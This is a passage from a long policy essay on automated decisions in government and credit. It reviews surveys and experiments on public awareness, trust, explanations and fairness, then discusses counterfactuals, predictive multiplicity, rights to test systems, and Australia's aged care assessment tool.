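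Swedes seem to know little more. In *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk report a survey from the same autumn in which 23 per cent of respondents knew that computers make some public-sector decisions. The survey went to a random sample of residents, about half of whom (1,801) replied. Swedish adults file a tax return every year, and the tax agency has gained more and more freedom to make the final decision automatically, so many of the 77 per cent who answered "no" have probably received an automated decision without realising it.

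There is less evidence for other countries. Kaun, Larsson and Masso surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden in autumn 2021 for *Automation scenarios* (2024). Their awareness questions were about people's rights over the data that automated systems use. Södertörn University, where Kaun is a professor, summarised an earlier paper by the same team as showing that people generally don't know those rights. The 2024 article also states that only a minority of citizens are aware of automated decisions in the public sector, but it cites research based on earlier rounds of the Swedish survey for this, so it doesn't show how many Germans or Estonians are aware of them.

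These surveys are good evidence of opacity at the most basic level, since people who don't know that programs make decisions can hardly ask how a program reached one. But they aren't evidence that understanding has declined, because none of the researchers asked whether people knew how human officials decide. Respondents might have done just as badly on that question.

### Trust and the feeling of control

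Many people worry about the use of AI in welfare assessments, although most have never heard of it. The share who were concerned rose from 44 to 59 per cent between the Ada Lovelace Institute's two surveys, but the institute warns that the two samples differed. A year later, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reported a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the charity Nesta. In the poll, 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it.

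General questions like these hide large differences between kinds of decision. In the Swedish survey, 77 per cent thought it appropriate for computers to decide about tax declarations, but only 29 per cent thought so for income support and 25 per cent for citizenship. Expected transparency doesn't appear to explain the gap, since about 70 per cent in each area expected computers to make decisions less transparent. Expectations of legal soundness varied much more. For tax, 72 per cent thought computers would make decisions more legally secure, against 46 per cent for income support and 36 per cent for citizenship. Swedes seem willing to accept less transparent tax decisions if they think the decisions will be legally sound.

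Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, separated two things that governments tend to lump together as transparency: whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether anyone explained the decision. Participants read about either a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of the effect carried over to trust in the human official. The effects were not equally robust in both cases, so a ministry that finds that an explanation reassures visa applicants cannot assume it will reassure people suspected of fraud.

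This favours individual explanations over published code, but it concerns how trustworthy a decision seemed. If the visa refusal was wrong, an applicant who trusted it more would be worse off.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British experiment that analysed answers from 1,198 people. Each person read short descriptions of three government tasks: processing tax, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk for bail decisions. Some versions described officials doing the tasks, while others described AI doing them and stressed the benefits. Average trust in government was 3.71 among people who read about AI, compared with 3.21 among those who read about officials. But people who read about AI also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

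Other participants read the same praise of AI followed by a paragraph about one of three risks: the government might come to depend on the system, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them. With each risk, participants reported less trust than those who read the version with officials. Their feeling of lost control averaged about 5.4 for each risk, compared with 4.14 for the version with officials, and roughly two-thirds of them wanted the state to use less AI.

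Some of the rise in trust may reflect participants agreeing with what they had just read. The text said that AI would make government more efficient, and one of the two statements that measured trust was that you can trust the government "to make quick and good decisions". The comparison also mixes the effect of AI with the effect of promising better service, because nobody read about officials getting faster. No version mentioned that offices run by people can be opaque and hard to challenge too. The experiment shows convincingly that people dislike opacity in an AI system once someone points it out. It does not show that they would mind it less in an official, which is the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues suspected.

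### How much a reason adds to perceived fairness

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three cases: an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place near her home, and a graduate who had applied for a master's programme in psychology. About half the participants saw decision letters signed by an official, and the rest saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Both sets of letters gave the same reasons.

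The reasons in the letters also varied. In the daycare case, one version said only that the authority could not offer the mother a place. A second added that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations, which does not explain why she was refused one. A third gave the general criteria, such as the capacity of the daycare centres and their distance from home. The most specific versions added to these criteria either the cause in her case, that the centres she had chosen were full, or a counterfactual explanation, that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

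Participants used seven-point scales to rate each decision and how the authority had treated the applicant. The table shows the differences in points from the ratings for an official's decision given without a reason, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Reason in the letter | An official decided | Software decided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 |
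| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual explanation | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Criteria and the cause | +0.82 | +0.64 |

People rated software roughly half a point below officials when the letter gave no individual reason. Including one reduced the gap to about 0.2 points, and almost eliminated it in the university case. The table also shows that people thought an automated refusal with an individual reason was fairer than an official's refusal that gave no reason or only cited the regulations. The content of the letter therefore affected perceived fairness more than who or what had made the decision.

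Reasons that only referred to the regulations also raised ratings, though less than individual reasons did. They raised the rating of an official's decision by 0.40 points and of an automated one by 0.30. In the university case, however, they raised the rating of an official's decision about as much as individual reasons did. Henning and Langenbach also asked people how understandable each decision was, but didn't test whether they had understood it. People who thought a decision was fair tended to think it was understandable.

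Adding a human reviewer can have a similar effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm were less fair than decisions by a human, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was cursory. Among Black liberals, human review reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

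Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight could make a flawed process look legitimate. Their cases come from courts and arbitration, so the result may not apply to a benefits office. If it does, the people affected would be poor judges of whether an official's involvement was meaningful, and many of their legal rights depend on whether it was. A claimant reading a letter can't tell whether the reviewer understood the system or just clicked "approve".

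### Testing what people learned

Americans can start drawing their Social Security pension at any age from 62 to 70. Waiting means larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on how long a person lives and, for couples, on both spouses' entitlements. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used this choice to test whether explanations teach people anything.

The experiment had 189 participants, recruited online and divided into three groups of 63. In each of ten practice scenarios, participants chose the age at which a person should file for benefits, then saw the correct answer. The first group saw nothing else. The second also got an empty explanation from an "AI agent", for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third got an explanation they could use, for example that this person will live a long time and should file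 later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more scenarios without help, and earned a bonus for accurate answers.

| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Usable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, people who had received usable explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). Empty explanations were no better than none. For an authority deciding whether to explain at all, the most important comparison is between usable explanations and none, and that result is less certain. People with usable explanations had errors about four months smaller, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), although they did earn significantly larger bonuses. They were still wrong by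 two and a half years on average, on a range of eight years.

Despite these differences, people who got empty explanations were as satisfied with the agent as people who got usable ones. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on satisfaction ratings alone. That seems right, but their satisfaction score is a slightly odd measure. It averages agreement with three statements, only one of which mentions the agent's explanations. The other two are about enjoying the agent or enjoying working with it. Usable explanations did somewhat better on a separate score for whether the explanations had helped people understand, but the researchers couldn't establish that the two groups really differed or that they were equivalent.

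The experiment is also about planning, since none of the participants had received a decision. It modestly supports Vredenburgh's claim that people who know the rules can arrange their lives around them. It doesn't show whether anyone could spot a mistake in a refusal.

Austria's public employment agency commissioned the AMS algorithm to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work from details such as age, education, nationality and work history. Counsellors would have used the scores to help decide who got what support, but the agency put the system on hold in 2021 after privacy objections and never used it live. In a small Austrian study, *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people without technical training a set of cards that answered up to 36 questions about the algorithm. Twelve people worked alone and the other 31 worked in eight groups.

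All of them then answered four multiple-choice questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald: whether he could change the data about him, whether the system would rate his chances as high, medium or low, which of three kinds of support he would get, and whether he could appeal. These questions are much closer to what an affected person needs to know than a rating of trust is. Someone who guessed every time would get about 1.7 out of four right.

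People working alone averaged 3.2 correct answers and people in groups 2.2. The two groups of current or former job-seekers, eight people in total, averaged 1.5. None of them got more than two right, which is no better than guessing. One of them compared the cards to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Another described themselves as too stupid for the task.

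These numbers are weak evidence. Members of a group shared information, so the eight job-seekers are closer to two observations than to eight. Nearly everyone who worked alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups, and several who worked alone were counsellors or managers in social services. Schmude and colleagues use the figures only to describe their participants, not to generalise. Still, it is worrying that the people the system would have scored got the least from an explanation carefully designed for beginners.

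The study also shows that people's sense of how well they understand can be a poor guide to what they know. After reading the cards, 27 of the 43 participants rated their understanding at four or five out of five, but 14 of those 27 had got two or fewer of the four questions right. The ratings also didn't rise much with study. Twelve people rated their understanding higher at the end, 11 rated it lower, and 20 didn't change. Some of this probably reflects learning, because a person who discovers how much there is to know may lower her rating. One participant said that her understanding was "good" both times but that the second "good" was much better informed.

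The cards could be useful even to people who scored low. One group, mostly staff from job counselling and training, failed to calculate Harald's score but noticed something strange in an example. The system gave a woman with a degree looking for IT work a 30 per cent chance of a job, but gave a man with only compulsory schooling looking for cleaning work 52 per cent. The group couldn't have checked either number, but they had found a good question to ask the agency. Edwards and Veale have this kind of use in mind when they say they would rather equip outside bodies than individuals.

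### When an empty explanation is good enough

Suppose an authority tests two refusal letters by asking recipients how satisfied they are with each. If an uninformative letter satisfies people as well as an informative one, the authority can't use the survey to decide which to send, and the uninformative letter is cheaper to write and harder to dispute. If the authority sends that letter, appeals might fall, which it could easily take as a sign that its letters were working.

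Henning and Langenbach's participants clearly preferred individual reasons to empty ones in most cases, so they did notice when a letter contained nothing about the applicant. The experiments therefore don't quite show that people are satisfied with empty explanations. Earlier research is also mixed. One study reviewed by Shymanski and colleagues found that empty explanations made a food recommendation system seem as trustworthy as real ones did, while two others found that empty explanations improved people's opinion of human decision-makers but not of machines.

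A specific but false reason is a more serious problem than an empty one, and none of these experiments tested it. Shymanski and colleagues deliberately excluded false explanations, and participants in the German study could not check whether the letters were true. If a program had refused the mother because it misread her address, and the letter said that her chosen daycare centres were full, participants would have read exactly the same words and presumably given the same high fairness ratings, even though the explanation was false.

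When the Ada Lovelace Institute told people that it may not always be possible to explain an AI system's decision, 62 per cent still thought an explanation should always accompany it. Only 8 per cent thought accuracy mattered more. Respondents weighed explanation against accuracy in the abstract, without seeing an actual explanation or being asked what they could do with it. A government could therefore fully meet the demand for explanations by sending letters that don't help anyone correct a mistake.

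Better measures aren't hard to design. A researcher could put an error in an applicant's file, show people the decision and the explanation, and count how many find the error. Even a short quiz before the satisfaction questions would help. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought they understood an AI system after reading explanations of single decisions, but lowered their estimate after taking a test.

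### Claimants and everyone else

People who don't depend on benefits may also misjudge those who do. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, reports three experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that would decide welfare claims faster but wrongly refuse more people. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

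On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved, and Britons would accept 5. In both countries, claimants were about 6 points less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, on the 100-point scale. Some participants had to predict the other group's answers. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid people for accurate predictions. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly, but American claimants were off by nearly 5 points. Knowing someone on benefits didn't measurably improve non-claimants' predictions.

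Differences of 4 to 6 points on such a scale are small, and both groups wanted roughly the same things. But the differences would all mislead a government in the same direction. Most voters, and presumably most officials who commission these systems, are not claimants, so a national poll will make AI look a little more acceptable than it is to the people whose claims it would decide.

Dong and colleagues also told some of their British participants that a claimant could ask a human for redress if she felt the program had wrongly refused her. These participants believed it, but it didn't noticeably change their preferences. In the Ada Lovelace survey, by contrast, 65 per cent said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology. Both results could be true, since people may like the idea of an appeal and still not want to need one. But the difference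 suggests some caution about what people say would reassure them.

Officials may also overestimate how much transparency reassures the public because they judge the public by their own reactions. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments on child protection decisions with 3,245 Finnish citizens and 842 senior administrators. Both groups thought the use of an algorithm was more legitimate if it was transparent and if humans kept some discretion, but the administrators responded more strongly.

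### What was at stake for the participants

Hardly anyone in these experiments stood to lose anything. Wuttke and colleagues paid participants 90 pence for a questionnaire that covered tax, welfare and bail and typically took six and a half minutes. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each description before moving on. Henning and Langenbach's participants judged how the state had treated an imaginary mother. Dong and colleagues, unusually, recruited real claimants, but asked them about invented programs. The Canadian visa applicants who compared refusals on Reddit had a lot at stake, but nobody tested what they had understood.

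It is hard to say which way using paid participants biases the results. A woman whose rent depends on a letter will probably read it more carefully than someone paid to read it, and she can notice a wrong figure more easily because she knows her own circumstances. But she may also be ill or frightened, or have nobody to ask.

Online panels are also biased because they include only people who can use a website and fill in a form. The German sample included no one over 69. Kaun and colleagues got answers from only 15 to 17 per cent of the people they approached. The Ada Lovelace researchers made a special effort to include people with few digital skills but still think they reached too few. In their survey, such people were somewhat more uncomfortable than others with AI making decisions that affect their lives. They would presumably also have the most trouble with an online explanation.

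These studies also lack the comparison that would matter most here, between how well people understand a decision when an official explains it and when a program does. Henning and Langenbach gave people the same reasons from an official and from software, but measured fairness. Shymanski and colleagues tested understanding, but only of explanations from a supposed AI agent.

An authority could run that experiment with real decisions. The IRS's trial of registered mail will vary how some notices reach people. An office could similarly vary who explains a refusal, with some letters from caseworkers and some from software. It could then phone a sample of recipients a few weeks later to find out which group understood more.

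## What a person needs in order to contest a score

A person may fully understand why a bank refused her and still be unable to tell whether the refusal was right. The experiments on explanations rarely tested whether people could tell, because participants could not check the information in the letters. Readers can check everything in a small invented example.

A bank gives each applicant an income index and a payment-history index, both between 0 and 1, and combines them:

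score = 0.4 × income index + 0.6 × payment-history index

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.65. One applicant has an income index of 0.8 and, according to the bank's records, a history index of 0.5. Her score is 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62, so the bank refuses her.

### Two ways to reach 0.65

She is 0.03 short. To make that up through payment history alone, she would need to raise that index by 0.03 ÷ 0.6 = 0.05, to 0.55. Through income alone, she would need to raise that index by 0.03 ÷ 0.4 = 0.075, to 0.875. The bank could therefore tell her that she would have got the loan with a history index of 0.55, or that she would have got it with an income index of 0.875. Both counterfactual explanations are true, and both reflect how the bank actually calculated her score.

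Now suppose the bank recorded a payment as late when she had made it on time, and her history index should have been 0.6. Her score would then be 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68, and the bank should have approved her. She can't learn this from either counterfactual. The one about income would lead her to think she needs a pay rise. The one about history would expose the mistake only if she knew her true index was above 0.55, and people seldom know the value of an index that a bank calculates internally.

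Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a mortgage applicant in a slightly better position. Her bank refuses her because its records wrongly show too much debt for her income. She can work out her debt-to-income ratio herself, so a counterfactual that gave the highest acceptable ratio would reveal the error. But nothing ensures that the bank will send her that counterfactual instead of another. Huang and Grote think it would be easier to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

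Researchers use the word "recourse" for advice on how to get a better result next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse presupposes that the decision was correct, while someone who contests a decision thinks it may be wrong. If a bank wrongly rejects a loan applicant and she follows its advice to spend a year improving her payment history, she will get a loan for which she already qualified.

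### When a counterfactual helps a challenge

A counterfactual is most useful to someone challenging a decision when it concerns something the organisation should not have considered. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, he needs little more evidence to demand a review. Huang and Grote also discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whom employers rejected after personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but only because he also had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his work.

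Making sure that people get the counterfactual they need is hard. The credit applicant could also have reached 0.65 with an income index of 0.83 and a history index of 0.53, or with endless other combinations. An organisation that chooses which counterfactual to send can pick one that doesn't embarrass it. Someone checking for discrimination also has to test combinations of characteristics, because a model might treat a Black man and a white woman fairly but reject a Black woman who would have succeeded as a white man. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of characteristics.

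Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and looked for the refused applicant who had come closest to approval. The model rejected this person's request for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so the model is probably wrong about one of the two amounts. But it might be wrong about the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct. The example is extreme, because they let the model grow without limits and it was right only 68 per cent of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Even with a better model, though, an inconsistency like this wouldn't by itself show which decision was wrong.

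The two papers disagree partly because they set different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision, whereas Huang and Grote require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. The odd result about the loan amount would justify a review but not overturning the decision.

### When another model would have approved her

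Suppose the bank's analysts had also built a model with the weights swapped, so that income counted for 0.6 and history for 0.4. The applicant would have scored 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 and got the loan, even with the mistake in her record.

The two models could be equally accurate but wrong about different people. An applicant with the opposite indexes, 0.5 for income and 0.8 for history, scores 0.68 under the bank's model and 0.62 under the swapped one. If both applicants would repay, and the models agree about everyone else, each model wrongly refuses one person. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models decide the same person's case differently. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce such disagreements, cites earlier researchers who called the result a "crisis of justifiability".

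*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement about one person with a conflict ratio, the share of comparable models whose decision is in the minority. The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The table applies five weightings to the applicant, assuming all five are equally accurate.

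| Weight on income | Weight on history | Score with the recorded history (0.5) | Score with the correct history (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.59, refused | 0.66, approved |
| 0.4 (the bank's model) | 0.6 | 0.62, refused | 0.68, approved |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65, approved | 0.70, approved |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68, approved | 0.72, approved |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71, approved | 0.74, approved |

With the recorded history, two of the five models refuse her, so the conflict ratio is 0.4. With the correct history, all five approve her and the ratio is 0. The mistake in her record caused the disagreement here, but a conflict ratio does not reliably reveal such mistakes. If the record had given her a history index of 0.2, all five models would have refused her, and the ratio of 0 would have made the refusal look sound.

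Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong decision is at least as high as the conflict ratio, provided that the applicant's data are correct and the bank's model is in effect picked at random from the comparable ones. In the example, two models in five are wrong if the bank ought to approve her, and three in five are wrong if it ought to refuse her, so the chance of an error is at least 40 per cent. The proof doesn't show which models are wrong. A high ratio means that the case was close, which is a good reason for a human to review it but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The bank may also have had good grounds for preferring its own model.

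Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied how often this happens with RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and applied them to 1,881 releases from 2019. All 78 models agreed in nearly 70 per cent of cases, and two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off, like the credit applicant. Studies of standard research datasets have often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that they found less partly because they accepted only models that met extra requirements, such as never raising a prisoner's score because of progress in rehabilitation.

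The amount of conflict also depends on what counts as "equally accurate". Singh and Castillo's 78 models were within about one percentage point of the best one they found. In an experiment on American survey data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within ten points of the best, which was about 78 per cent accurate. A wider margin includes more models with conflicting predictions, so a bank that calculated its own conflict ratios could keep them low by choosing a narrow margin.

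Singh and Castillo propose that when models disagree, each prisoner should get the lowest risk score any of them produces. They call this a built-in appeal, because prisoners get the result of a successful objection without having to object. In their test, this rule wrongly flagged 28 per cent of those who did not reoffend, compared with 47 per cent for a more complex model that an outside audit had recommended. But it missed 31 per cent of those who did reoffend, compared with 12 per cent for the complex model.

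The argument for the trade-off is that prisoners are harmed when a model overestimates their risk. The same argument would apply to a fraud score that can stop someone's benefits. It is less convincing for loans, because approval harms a borrower who can't repay.

### Records, tests and further facts

Freiesleben and colleagues want people to receive evidence of predictive multiplicity in their own cases. They also want people to be able to see the data behind the decision, try out a limited number of changes to that data, and submit facts that the model left out.

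For the credit applicant, the data matter most, since only her record contains the mistake. She would need to see the entry for the late payment, not just the index, to compare it with her bank statements.

A test query would tell her whether the mistake was worth pursuing. If she entered 0.6 for her history and got back 0.68, correcting the record would get her the loan, but she would still have to prove that she had paid on time. Queries can also reveal things that an ordinary refusal letter would not. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that gave identical results for every person in the data, although gender influenced one and the other used income and tax history. A refused woman could not tell from her result which model the lender had used, but she might find out by running a test with only her gender changed.

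Further facts matter when the record is correct but incomplete. Suppose the applicant did pay late, during three months when her employer failed to pay her wages, and the formula has no place for the missing wages. Huang and Grote give the example of a vegan whom a model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much of it.

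Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more facts into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker uses the facts perfectly. Bank staff won't always do that, and applicants will mostly volunteer facts that help their case. Being able to add facts therefore helps little unless someone has the time and authority to weigh them.

### Where a challenge can fail

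Stewart's collection of court cases suggested that access to evidence mattered more than the quality of an explanation. He identifies five points at which a challenge can fail. A bank might give a loan applicant no reason for its decision, which he calls opacity. It might blame her payment history but not let her see the entry, so that she has an explanation without evidence. She might have proof that she paid on time but nowhere to send it, or she might reach a complaints office that has no criteria for deciding. Finally, the bank might admit its mistake but not correct the record or reconsider the loan.

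Both counterfactuals would help her understand the score, but they wouldn't give her anything else she needs to contest it. CK, the Austrian phone customer, got as far as winning a judgment, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it.

To deal with the lack of evidence, Stewart proposes a right to test the system. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application. She would see the resulting scores but not the model itself. Unlike with an ordinary counterfactual explanation, she would choose what to change. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that had decided her case, and if it hadn't kept that version, the presumption would be in her favour.

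Stewart invents the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 when applying for a job with a cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The higher score wouldn't automatically get her the job, but she could appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. She would have a right to that justification even if a person had made the final decision with the help of the score.

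Maria's test works because her graduation year should not matter. The credit applicant's rise from 0.62 to 0.68 would not show a fault in the model, because payment history is supposed to count. Stewart's right is well suited to finding discrimination and oversensitivity to wording. But a person with a mistake in her record needs to see the record before a test can help her.

### Describing a decision and justifying it

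In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that even an accurate account of a model is the wrong thing to give a borrower. A judge doesn't have to report how her mind wandered during the hearing, but she has to set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to her conclusion. If she relies on an expert, she can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank using a credit score has a similar duty.

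He bases this partly on the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if that processing alone did not decide the outcome. The directive also requires the assessment to use relevant and accurate financial information.

Under this approach, the bank would tell the applicant which payments it considered late, why late payments matter to whether she can repay, and which legal or contractual provisions it applied. In the example, this would help her more than either counterfactual, because the bank would have to identify the payment it had wrongly recorded.

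But a justification may not describe how the decision was actually made. A bank could write a sensible paragraph about late payments when the model had marked the applicant down for her postcode. Górski also goes too far in treating formulas and weights as useless to consumers. With the two weights and the cut-off, the applicant could work out that a history index of 0.6 was enough. She needs both an accurate account of the calculation and reasons that would make the refusal lawful if the facts were right.

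### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Authorities object that people who can test a system will learn to cheat it. As with SyRI's indicators, the risk depends on what the system measures. A borrower who pays on time only to raise a credit score is still doing what the bank wants. But a fraudster who learns that a benefits office looks for several claims from one address can use several addresses.

Stewart replies that Americans have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 by sending them matched pairs of applicants, without the predicted wave of gaming. This is a reasonable precedent for credit and hiring, but not for fraud controls, because testing a fraud control can reveal how to evade it, while catching a landlord discriminating doesn't teach the tester how to deceive him. Stewart accepts this difference and proposes that licensed representatives or regulators test fraud systems on people's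 behalf, after a delay where necessary. A person wrongly flagged for fraud would depend on someone else to ask the right questions.

Organisations could cheat too, by making the test version behave better than the one that decides real cases. Stewart suggests unannounced checks and penalties.

Queries could also expose trade secrets, perhaps more than Stewart allows. He argues that 50 queries are far too few to reconstruct a system with 10 to 50 inputs. This may be true of complicated models, but the credit applicant could recover the bank's formula with three queries. If she entered 0 for both indexes, then 1 for income alone, then 1 for history alone, she would get back 0, 0.4 and 0.6. A score that adds up weighted inputs takes only one more query than it has inputs. RisCanvi has 43 inputs and uses logistic regression, a closely related formula, so about 44 queries could be enough if the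 interface accepted any values and returned exact scores. A bank could make this harder by returning rounded scores, or only "approved" or "refused", but the applicant would then learn less about her own case.

Meeting the other demands would reveal much less. Her payment record is information about her, and a conflict ratio is a single number that reveals little about how the model works. A claimant's data could still show which sources a fraud team watches, so an authority might have a case for withholding some of it.

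Costs also vary with the demand. Stewart notes that Americans dispute about 8 million credit-report entries a year, about 4 per cent of the 200 million people with active credit, at a cost of $5 to $10 per dispute. From such figures he estimates that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system, though disputing an entry is simpler than testing a model. Checking for predictive multiplicity can take little computing for small models. In a simulation by Frohnapfel and colleagues, 200 models trained on resampled data were enough to find most of the conflicting cases. Paying staff to consider the facts people submit would probably cost much more than any of the computing. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it is questionable whether an organisation that can't afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all.

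### Individual challenges and collective audits

Huang and Grote compare someone contesting a score to a patient with an unexplained headache. The patient knows his own life better than anyone but may not realise which detail matters, so he needs a doctor who asks the right questions. Huang and Grote propose giving people case workers who know the law, the subject and the model. Stewart proposes running a standard set of tests automatically and funding professional testers, just as civil rights organisations use trained staff, rather than ordinary flat-hunters, to test landlords for discrimination. By proposing this support, Huang, Grote and Stewart concede much of Edwards and Veale's argument that individuals can't be expected to police algorithms alone.

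Whether audits would do better depends on the kind of error. An audit of the bank's model would not have helped the credit applicant, because the model worked correctly on the data it received. Auditors who checked a sample of credit files might have learned how often late payments were recorded wrongly, but they would probably not have picked hers, and only she knew she had paid on time.

The choice between equally accurate models is better suited to collective review, because it affects everyone near the cut-off and someone with one refusal letter can't tell that the choice existed. Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk rule would settle that choice for all of them at once. Discrimination claims need both collective review and individual challenges, because an audit can find an average difference between groups but can't prove that a particular woman's refusal was wrong.

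### What a simple public rule already provides

Many of these demands arise because the model is secret, complicated or both. If the bank published its formula and cut-off, the applicant could work out as many counterfactuals as she liked herself. A rule in legislation, such as the income threshold for Britain's Child Benefit charge, also largely avoids predictive multiplicity. Parliament could have set a different threshold, but it chose this one openly and does not present it as the most accurate prediction about each parent. The rule is also the legal justification for the result, provided the program applies it correctly.

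To contest a score, a person needs to see what the authority has recorded about her, have a chance to add facts, and have somewhere to complain. A public rule does not provide these things, and the British parents who lost Child Benefit because of faulty travel records needed them more than a clearer rule.

A simple score can be nearly as accurate as a complicated one. Singh and Castillo used the Catalan data to compare a points score with whole-number weights to the more complex model from the audit. Accuracy, averaged between people who reoffended and people who did not, was 70.0 per cent for the points score and 70.7 per cent for the complex model. For that task, at least, prisons could use a score that inmates could add up themselves if they could see what staff had entered for each item.

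## More capable AI as administrator and as explainer

A score that people can add up themselves is of limited use if nobody is allowed to correct a plainly wrong result. Older Australians make this complaint about the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets how much government-funded help they get at home. An assessor visits or telephones and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm then assigns a funding level. Since November 2025 assessors have not been allowed to change that level, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Early guidance from the health department had promised them an override, but the override was dropped before the tool went live.

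On paper, these are assisted decisions, because in law a person still makes them. According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates choose the funding level, but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. But if a family asks why the funding is so low, a delegate may be able to say little more than that the algorithm produced that level from the recorded answers, even if she disagrees with the result.

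The department received 989 requests for review after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25. By early June 2026 it had finished 606 of them. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59 per cent of these 224. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. The jump in requests is harder to interpret, because a new home-support programme began in the same month and some people may have objected to its funding levels rather than to the algorithm.

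EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had run the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The Senate had voted earlier in the year to let them overrule the tool (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*), but the bill stalled after the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate. The government has instead promised a law letting people intervene when a result is "clearly incorrect", which the industry body Ageing Australia welcomed. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

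In the meantime, assessors may reopen and amend an assessment. Sector experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* call this change a workaround. Assessors can revise the answers but not the conclusion, so they may be tempted to adjust the answers until they get the funding level they think is right, much as Colorado's officials entered fictitious data to get around faulty rules. That is a risk rather than a finding. If it happened, the file would misdescribe the person assessed, and nobody reading it later could tell why that person got their funding.

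### A law that lets computers exercise discretion

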